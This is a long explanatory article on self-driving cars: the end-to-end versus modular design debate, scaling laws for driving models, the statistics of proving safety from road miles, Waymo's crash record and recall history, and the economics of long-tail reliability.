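Wayve, a British company, sells an end-to-end system to carmakers, including Nissan. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. Wayve instead wants to "amortize our costs over one large intelligence" and adapt it quickly to each customer. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups Waabi, a Canadian company best known for driverless trucks, with Tesla and Wayve. These companies say their systems can reason somewhat as people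 do.

Self-driving cars that can read unfamiliar roads as they go should be cheaper to bring to new cities, because nobody has to survey the roads first. Waymo's cars carry high-definition maps, made before the service opens, that record things like lanes and kerbs. Tesla uses no such maps, according to the profile of Elluswamy that accompanies *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), and hopes to extend its driverless taxi service to its entire fleet. But Waymo doesn't build a new driving system for each city either. Dolgov said that most driving skills carry over, though how often a car needs them varies by city. For example, dense crowds are common in San Francisco, but a car in Phoenix also has to deal with them outside schools and shopping malls.

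### Written reasoning for rare situations

Networks that learn by imitating human drivers have few examples of rare situations to learn from. Nvidia, which sells computers and software for cars, tries to address this with Alpamayo, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path.

Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version. The model receives video from two forward-facing cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then produces a path for about the next six seconds. At an all-way stop, for instance, it wrote that the car had to yield to two vehicles already in the intersection.

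Teaching the model to reason like this took a lot of design work. Nvidia's researchers defined a fixed list of 15 driving decisions, such as yielding, changing lanes or moving over slightly within a lane. Human labellers and a separate AI model then assigned these decisions to recorded clips and identified the causes of each decision. They could cite only causes visible before the decision, so that the model wouldn't learn to explain its actions by events that hadn't happened yet. The resulting dataset has 700,000 clips.

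Adding the reasoning reduced the error in the predicted path by 12% on difficult recorded scenes, compared with about 5% on a more ordinary set. The error was the distance between the human driver's path and the best of six predicted paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model controlled the car, but the other traffic didn't react to it. The car left the drivable area 11% of the time instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. The distance between incidents for which the car was at fault hardly changed, at 0.87 km compared with 0.86 km. These results are modest evidence that reasoning helps in rare situations.

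Nvidia's researchers also used reinforcement learning to improve a small version of the model. They added one reward at a time:

| What the training rewarded | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement between reasoning and path (0–1) | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| The same, plus agreement with the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
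| The same, plus safe driving | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding the model for good reasoning somewhat changed how it responded to traffic cones. Before this training, it described a construction site as ordinary traffic. Afterwards, it wrote that the car should move right to avoid the barriers. But when this was the only reward, the explanations improved while the car followed them less often. The learning method was general, but people still had to notice this problem and design another reward to fix it.

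Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* reports that Nvidia has since enlarged the models from 10 billion to 32 billion parameters and added a view all around the car and automatic labelling that takes days instead of months. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), Nvidia intended the first release as a teacher for smaller models, alongside a separate safety system. Speed remains a constraint, which NVIDIA's November post *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses.

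### Does driving have a scaling law?

If driving improves with scale as language modelling does, developers can expect steady gains from more data and computing. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) tested whether it does in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 transformers with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of traffic and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

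The researchers trained models of different sizes with the same total computing power, found which size did best, and repeated this for seven computing budgets. The best sizes followed

parameters ∝ C^0.63 and training examples ∝ C^0.44

where C is computing power. With ten times as much computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and learns from about 2.8 times as many examples. Prediction error fell roughly as a power law. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Driving may require less stored knowledge than language, and most driving data shows ordinary things like going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. The second reason fits the theories of the long tail well.

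Better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better driving, and earlier studies had often found a mismatch between the two. A model that predicts from recordings always starts from a situation that a human driver created, so its earlier mistakes don't affect what it faces next, as they would if it were driving. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted their models to drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among simulated road users, some of which could react. Ten times a second, the system generated 128 possible paths and chose one close to the average that also made good progress. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than a human driver had.

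Failures fell as computing power increased, again roughly as a power law. The researchers had chosen the scenarios to be interesting and varied, so this is decent evidence that scale helps on more than empty streets. It doesn't show which kinds of failure disappeared, or whether the system still failed every time in some rare kind of situation. The largest computing budget was only a few hundred times the smallest, which the researchers warn is too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

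Baniodeh and colleagues' curves fit better with a constant added, which means that error may level off above zero. Some error may remain because nobody can predict traffic perfectly. But they also suspect that their models got too little information from perception, which gave them boxes, positions and speeds instead of images. Waymo's own researchers are therefore raising a concern close to Elluswamy's complaint about interfaces.

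The experiments also gave some evidence that learning carries over between tasks. Models trained only on other road users could predict the Waymo car's own movements reasonably well. Ten miles of other road users' recorded movements were about as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, though, so video from other sources might be less useful.

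### The argument of August 2026

Waymo reopened the dispute over design with its ten lessons. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried the same tools as its rivals and found that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". He pointed out that even the largest models still make things up, and that no one can undo a car's mistake by refreshing the page. Axios reported no figures from these trials, so outsiders can't tell how far the systems fell short or how hard Waymo tried to improve them.

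The companies differ on several things besides the network:

| Question | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras only |
| Detailed maps | Yes, as one more source of information | No |
| Final decision | Separate software checks each path | One network goes from camera images to controls |
| Way to driverless operation | Build for it from the start | Improve a system that customers supervise |

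The choice of sensors doesn't clearly support either side of the general-method dispute, because lidar is expensive engineering but helps in many rare situations at once. Dolgov said that a long-tail case for one sensor can be "a piece of cake" for another. Thirumalai said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with fewer. Musk says that cameras and AI are enough, and that cheap cars can spread much faster. Stratechery gives a reported cost of $200,000 for each of Waymo's fifth-generation cars, although the next generation has fewer sensors.

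Waymo argues that a map of a road's permanent features lets the car's computer devote more processing to what has changed, and helps when visibility is poor. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that a car needs a map to be safe.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery applied Sutton's argument in Tesla's favour in October 2024. He accepted that a mixture of approaches worked better at the time, but doubted that it would lead to cars that can drive anywhere. Tesla's fleet was also collecting data on a scale Waymo couldn't match. Waymo replies that miles driven under human supervision are the wrong kind of data, because the driver prevents many situations from developing and the car never has to get itself out of them. Waymo therefore calls the gradual improvement of driver assistance a "false summit".

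Waymo has a much stronger record than Tesla so far, with over 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, compared with the 380,000 that Electrek reports for Tesla. But Waymo combines lidar, maps, a validation layer and years of testing, so its record can't show which of these is essential. Neither company appears to have published a road test that changes just one of them.

Each company also has a commercial reason to argue as it does. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants would favour a company with a long head start in testing. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar and promised their owners that software would make the cars driverless. Wayve needs a system that carmakers can fit to many different models, and Nvidia makes money if more companies try to build driverless cars. Electrek's Fred Lambert, who doubts Tesla's approach, says he doesn't know whether Waymo is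 right, but he sees no clear evidence yet that Tesla's system generalises as its supporters expect.

### One algorithm inside much engineering

The companies agree more about learning than their public argument suggests. Waymo and Nvidia both use transformers, imitation of human drivers, reinforcement learning and distillation, and Tesla also trains a large network on recorded driving. Over about 15 years, Waymo moved from many specialised models to a few large ones, as the general-method view would predict. The claim that one learning method is enough for all parts of driving therefore looks fairly strong.

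The claim that one system is enough is weaker. Waymo's foundation model comes close to being a single system, but Waymo adapts it into three teacher models, distils those into student models and adds a separate check. Tesla says it uses a single network for driving, but its record of driving without human supervision is still short.

Building self-driving systems still appears to require hand work. People now write fewer rules about how to drive and spend more of their effort on choosing data, designing rewards, building simulators and deciding when a new version is safe to release. Dolgov recommended making "your big hammer as big as possible", meaning that the main learned system should handle as many situations as possible. Engineers then have to find out what it still can't handle. He said that evaluating a driverless car is in many ways as hard as building it.

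Tesla could change this assessment. If its cars drove unsupervised in dozens of cities without lidar or detailed maps, and were about as safe as Waymo's, much of Waymo's extra engineering would look unnecessary. Outsiders would still need to know how much work Tesla had put into each city.

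## The road record of driverless cars

Serious failures are rare, which limits how much road records can settle this argument. In US traffic, about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven, so a company can run driverless taxis for years without learning whether they kill fewer people than human drivers would.

### How many miles are enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, did the calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They then worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, then

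chance of no deaths in m miles = e^(−r × m)

At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death falls to 5% when r × m is about 3. Human drivers have a rate of 0.0000000109, so m is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

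Even then, engineers would know only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because the chance variation in a count of n events is about √n, and 1.96 ÷ √96 is 0.2. If the cars kill as often as human drivers do, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are much easier to measure. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first test requires fewer than 4 million miles without an injury.

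The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. A new release can introduce a fault, so miles driven with old software are only partial evidence about the new release.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

The rarity of dangerous moments hampers training as well as testing. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named the problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recorded moment in a million is dangerous, and that a network learns from batches of 1,000 moments. About 99.9% of the batches then contain no danger, and in the occasional batch that does, the network has a single dangerous example to learn from. If something has frequency p, an estimate based on n examples has a relative error of about 1 ÷ √(n × p), so a developer would need about 100 million moments to get the error down to 10%.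 A traffic scene also has many variables, such as the position and speed of every car, and the dangerous combinations are sparse among the possible ones.

Simulation can make dangerous moments more common. Testers let simulated drivers behave badly far more often than real ones do, then correct for this by giving each crash a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs in real traffic ÷ how often it occurs in the test

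Suppose another driver cuts in too sharply once in 100,000 real encounters, and a simulator makes it happen once in ten. Because the simulator makes the event 10,000 times more common, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce five crashes, the estimated real rate is one crash in 2 million encounters. Measuring that rate would have taken millions of ordinary encounters. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the simulated drivers to choose the moments when bad behaviour matters most, and left uneventful moments out of the training data. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

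The method works well for dangers that people know how to simulate. But testers have to know roughly how often each situation occurs on real roads, and a situation that the simulator never generates gets no weight. A simulator full of aggressive drivers would never have revealed how a car responds to a school bus. Companies still depend heavily on what their cars encounter on real roads to find failures of that kind.

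### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first test. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

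| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury when one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. That probably explains part of the last row, because even a perfect driver can't do much about being hit from behind while waiting at a light.

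Researchers built the benchmark by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles passenger vehicles drove on the same types of road in each city. They gave more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo drives most, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports it has to file with the regulator, NHTSA, even for minor damage.

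People don't report all their crashes to the police, so the benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% that go unreported. That share may vary by city, but even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human benchmark. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

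The benchmark has more important limitations. It leaves out freeways, so it can't show how Waymo compares with people there. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, said that other children and a crossing guard were nearby and that Waymo reported minor injuries. Average crash rates can't show whether a careful parent would have driven more slowly there.

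Earlier peer-reviewed research reached similar conclusions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises a study of 56 million driverless miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo employees led the study, but others can check it because the crash reports behind it are public. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Some safety advocates still call the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026).

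The rise from 85% to 95% is weak evidence of steady improvement, because three serious crashes are so few that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The evidence of improvement is stronger for crashes in general. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

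There is still little evidence on deaths, because human drivers at the national rate would have caused about three in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. The evidence on injuries is strong, and injuries are a large part of what people mean when they ask whether a car is safe on city streets.

### Tesla and the other companies

Tesla has no comparable record. The 380,000 driverless miles that Electrek reported are about a seven-hundredth of Waymo's total. Over that distance, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rates would have had one or two injury crashes and less than a one-in-ten chance of a serious one. Having no serious crashes, or one or two minor ones, would therefore be almost no evidence of how Tesla's safety compares with that of human drivers. Miles that customers drive while supervising the software can't substitute for driverless miles.

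NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built driverless taxi, one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. An investigation isn't a finding of fault. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox both claim their cars are safer than human drivers.

Most other companies are still testing. A California State Assembly paper on the industry reports that 36 companies could test with a human driver in the car, down from a peak of 58, and six could test without one. California's permit holders together recorded about 4.2 million driverless test miles in the year to November 2025. Those miles are enough to reveal a very high injury rate if there were one, but far too few to compare rates of rare failures.

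### How Cruise lost its permits

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was Waymo's closest rival until October 2023, and it too claimed fewer crashes than human drivers. That month in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. But the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

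Pulling over after a minor collision is usually right, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. The engineers evidently hadn't planned for a person under the car. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere and recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them in place after such a crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

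The technical fault seems to have been fairly easy to fix. Cruise failed mainly because regulators no longer trusted it, so its closure is weak evidence that engineers couldn't have fixed the software. The closure does show how much one rare case can matter to a company whose average record looks good.

### School buses: one description, several faults

Waymo has had more time to fix its rare failures, and its recall filings show what happened afterwards. A recall here is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. The cars rarely need to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns them and can update their software remotely.

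US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had no known conflict with the stopping rule until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

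Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, called one such incident an "edge case". Stopped school buses are common on weekday mornings, but it was unusual for a change to a general predictor in the software to set off an old feature. Wentworth's argument about long tails concerned this kind of interaction between subsystems.

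Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and, between 5 and 17 November, released a correction that gave staying stopped priority over not blocking the bus. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars on 10 December and linked 12 police citations to the fault. The Austin school district, which counted all illegal passes in its area regardless of cause, had already recorded 20 by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

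Waymo then took two cars to Austin and spent about four hours testing them with seven school buses from different manufacturers. An official who helped with the tests said in a document published by the Oregon Legislature that Waymo "had another two or three violations" afterwards. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 violations in all by late January.

One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on a four-lane street in Austin and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, adds that five human drivers passed the same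 bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

In this case the car correctly stopped and treated its reading of the scene as uncertain, and the human backup made the mistake. The November software change couldn't have prevented that. Incidents of cars passing school buses therefore involve at least two kinds of failure, software errors and human errors.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

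That quiet period is reasonably good evidence, if citations are a fair guide. The 12 citations in the filing fell within about 50 days, roughly one every four days. A 90% cut would reduce that to about one every 40 days. By the same reasoning as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, about four months without a citation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at least that far. Waymo has gone longer than that, even excluding the summer holidays, and with a larger fleet. But fixing the problem took several rounds of work, and in December 2025 the company had only a few weeks of evidence that its first repair was enough.

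### Flooded roads: keeping cars away from the problem

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Its perception system had identified the hazard, so the error came later, in the decision to keep driving.

Waymo responded that day by keeping its cars away from places where they might meet such a flood. It tightened its weather limits and changed the maps for its entire fleet of 3,791 cars, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report once it had one.

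The restrictions didn't immediately solve the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. A map can exclude roads that usually flood, but a blocked drain can flood a road for the first time. In a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the company also promised more software safeguards and stricter rules for intense rain.

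Such restrictions can be good engineering. People stay off the roads in severe storms too, and a company whose cars can't yet judge water well should keep them away from it. But a restriction prevents the failure without giving the car the missing ability. Crash statistics also don't count the trips that passengers lose.

### Closed freeway lanes: repair, return and ban

Waymo's trouble with closed roads began before it carried passengers on freeways. In April 2024, one of its cars in San Francisco pulled into a coned-off area on a freeway ramp, and other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it. Six Waymo cars got stuck there. Their only other way out was the freeway, which they weren't yet allowed to use without a human driver, as The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported.

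The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Dolgov, its co-chief executive, described freeway driving at the time as "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron. The first serious run of failures came five months later:

- On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures.
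- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- On 8 June, the company decided on a recall of 3,871 cars. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June.

The Phoenix repair was mainly operational. It gave the cars better information about closures, which helps them avoid listed ones, but it didn't enable them to interpret cones reliably. The June remedy changed how the cars recognise and respond to construction zones.

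*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The department noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and the company's corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a second recall, for all 4,488 cars in its fleet. At the end of the month, its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

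The repair appears to have failed, though the incident counts leave some doubt. There were 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November. Waymo's fleet and freeway service had grown in between, and in August it expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The rate per freeway mile may therefore have fallen considerably. Outsiders can't tell whether the same fault returned or the cars met new arrangements of cones and signs unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage and a description of each incident.

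California's order also covered a different kind of event, in which a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police running a *traffic break* on 6 November. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the journalist Hogan recalled that he had never heard of the manoeuvre when he first encountered one in California. He was confused, but police were swerving in front of him with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them.

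Hogan's reaction shows what supporters of a general method hope for. He had no training on traffic breaks, but he knew enough about police and roads to work out a safe response. Waymo's car didn't manage this, even though the company builds its driving software from a broad foundation model. According to NHTSA's filing, the June update had improved how the cars responded to emergency vehicles when the cars detected that they might be in a construction zone. If that wording is exact, the repair was too narrow to cover police on an open freeway.

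### Police hand signals: forgetting an instruction

On the day Waymo filed its second freeway recall, it also filed one for intersections where people direct traffic. This recall follows a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes. An officer signalled to the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

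The car had detected the officer and followed the instruction, but wrongly stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update was completed six months after the crash, compared with about two months from the first known school bus event to a completed software release.

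Waymo hasn't published the details that would show how general this repair is. If the system now remembers an instruction until somebody cancels it, it would also do better with crossing guards and construction workers, but if it only waits longer when a police officer disappears behind a truck, the repair would cover much less. A few weeks without a similar crash isn't enough to determine which of these Waymo built.

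### How both records can be true

Waymo's good average crash rate is compatible with its repeated failures mainly because crash rates count only harm. A car that illegally passes a school bus or drives along an empty closed lane doesn't raise the rate unless it hits something. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November would appear in the crash table, even if the benchmark included freeways.

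These incidents are also very rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week by May, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 trips, and most trips don't go near a closed freeway lane. Regulators still care about them because construction workers, unlike taxi passengers, don't choose to take the risk.

Driverless cars are also more likely than human drivers to repeat one another's mistakes. When a person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. Waymo's cars run much the same software, and for each recall the company estimated that all the affected cars had the defect. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in one day. Shared software also allows a successful repair to reach every car within days or weeks.

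A driverless car's average safety record can hide faults that could occasionally do great damage, but judging the car only by its strangest failures would be at least as misleading. If Waymo's benchmark is roughly right, replacing its cars with average human drivers would have led to more than 800 additional injury crashes.

### Can engineers repair cases one at a time?

The filings provide a fairly direct test of the claim that case-by-case repair can't work. They rarely show whether engineers retrained a network or changed a written rule, so the table separates changes in how the car behaves from restrictions on where it may go.

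| Case | Repair | Type | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, November 2025 | Staying put takes priority over not blocking the bus | Behaviour | More violations, then no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Weather limits and map changes | Restriction | Cars entered flooded streets, and Waymo paused service in two states |
| Planned freeway closures, April 2026 | Better information about closures | Mainly operations | Cars entered other closed lanes in May |
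| Closed freeway lanes, June 2026 | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed, remote help | Behaviour and operations | Eleven incidents in October and November |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | No freeway trips | Restriction | Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month |
| Officers directing traffic, autumn 2026 | Software update | Behaviour | Too early to judge |

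Better recognition of construction zones almost certainly involved learning, because Waymo's perception relies on trained networks. The new priorities could be learned or written by engineers. The clearest successes and failures don't divide cleanly between learned and hand-written changes, and the restrictions mostly gave engineers time to work on fixes.

Repairs can work, at least for driving at the level Waymo has reached. School bus violations appear to have become much rarer. An earlier federal investigation, which began in May 2024 with 22 reports of collisions and other unexpected behaviour, ended after Waymo updated its software, as Baron noted. The company's injury rate is less than a fifth of the human benchmark, with a system that engineers have been correcting for years. If failures were spread evenly over billions of unrelated kinds, as in Wentworth's most pessimistic example,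 repairs could hardly have contributed to that low rate. We can't tell from the record how much they did contribute, because better general models probably account for a good deal of the low rate.

Repairing the cause of one incident often doesn't prevent the broader category of failure that people care about. The school bus fault recurred through a remote assistant, and better information about planned closures in Phoenix didn't keep cars out of coned lanes near San Francisco. Engineers who rely on repairs alone may therefore have to keep making them for a very long time.

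Hogan thinks companies will have to solve the social problems of driving as they encounter them, "recall by recall". His own first traffic break suggests that people need fewer such lessons, because they can apply what they already know. No driverless car's public record shows that it can do the same across many kinds of rare event. Waymo's foundation model doesn't yet seem to have removed the need for repairs.

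InsideEVs has reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about four and a half times as many as it recalled in November. If the larger fleet returned to freeways with the same rate of closed-lane incidents per car, there would be about 49 incidents in 40 days instead of 11. Waymo would have to cut the rate by nearly 80% to keep the number at 11, where it was when California banned its cars from freeways.

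## What products show: the value of the last per cent

Companies automate a job mainly to save on labour costs. If a system still needs a person for a small part of the job, the company may save a much smaller share of those costs than the share of the job it has automated. Driverless taxi companies, lenders and software companies have all had this problem.

### A human on one trip in a hundred

Wentworth wrote about how the long tail affects a product's value before he argued that engineers can't repair it one failure at a time. Suppose a car drives itself safely on 99% of trips, but a person has to step in to prevent an accident on the other 1%. He guessed that this car would have less than 10% of the value of one that never needs a person, and maybe less than 1%. Nobody knows beforehand which trip will go wrong, so somebody has to watch the road on all of them. A car that needed no driver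 would give American workers about an extra hour every weekday. He accepted that cruise control and automatic emergency braking are worth something, but far less than that.

He had run into the problem at a mortgage start-up. A loan has to meet a list of conditions before approval, and the company expected to automate at least 90% of them, weighted by how often they came up, which turned out to be feasible. But most loans had something odd about them, such as income from alimony, an unfinished roof repair or an ex-spouse on the title. Although each oddity was uncommon, staff still had to work on most loans, so the company couldn't offer instant decisions.

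Suppose every loan has ten conditions, and software handles each one automatically 90% of the time. If the conditions are independent, about 35% of loans (0.9^10) will not need a human.

| Each condition handled automatically | Loans that need no human |
|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Oddities in real loans aren't independent. A self-employed applicant who has just divorced may have several at once, which leaves more of the other loans without any. If all the oddities fell on the same tenth of loans, the other 90% would need no human.

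The saving also depends on how much the human has to do. In the example, the average loan has one condition that the software can't handle. If an employee could settle that condition without reading the rest of the file, the company would save about 90% of the work. But mortgage conditions affect one another. For example, one document may be acceptable only if another is missing. An employee who has to read the whole file to settle one condition does most of the job, so the saving is closer to 35%.

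Wentworth thought that companies could avoid the problem if one person could oversee many tasks at once. This doesn't work if the person has to react quickly, as in a car about to crash, or needs the whole context, as with the loans. Companies can also sort cases in advance. If a taxi company knew which trip in a hundred would need help, it could send a driver only on that one. But one reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that people who rarely have to step in get little practice and may do badly when they are needed.

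### Thresholds

Shah agreed that much of the value is in the long tail, but he thought that a product's value rises quickly once its failure rate falls below some threshold. He gave three reasons:

- Some failures are unacceptable, as with self-driving cars.
- A low failure rate still causes many failures when people use the product a lot. If cars broke down every 10,000 miles, many owners would have to deal with it several times a year.
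- People want to build on a product without worrying about it. Shah wouldn't use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save his work.

In his made-up example, a product that fails 0.1% of the time gets 1% of its potential market, one that fails 0.01% of the time gets half, and one that fails 0.001% of the time gets 99%. Almost all the value therefore comes from raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.999%. Once a product starts to sell, its developers also attract more investment, which they can use to reduce failures further.

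If Shah is right, steady technical progress could look like years of commercial failure followed by sudden success. Waymo's expansion has roughly followed this pattern. In a 2026 podcast interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Dolgov said that Waymo took about eight years to get from its first fully driverless operation to carrying passengers in four cities. It had recently opened in four more on a single day. But Waymo had also made its driving system more general by then, so each new city probably took less work. Dolgov said the company still has to collect data, adapt the system and validate it for a place like London.

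The threshold also depends on who is judging. In *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026), the NPR reporter recalls calling a Waymo in Los Angeles and causing trouble for construction workers trying to get a large truck through an intersection. The workers would count this as a failure, even if a passenger might not. California likewise barred Waymo from its freeways over incidents that hurt nobody.

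This makes sales a poor measure of technical progress in the dispute about general methods. A system can improve for years without earning anything, and sales can boom even if the technology hasn't suddenly improved.

### How much does each nine cost?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that progress towards a reliable product is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years, or roughly two years for each.

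Karpathy said his experience had left him very unimpressed by demonstrations. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought driverless cars were very close. But even 30 perfect rides in a row would show only that the car fails on fewer than one ride in ten, with 95% confidence.

If every nine takes the same amount of work, c, then

share of cases that fail after total work E = 10^(−E/c)

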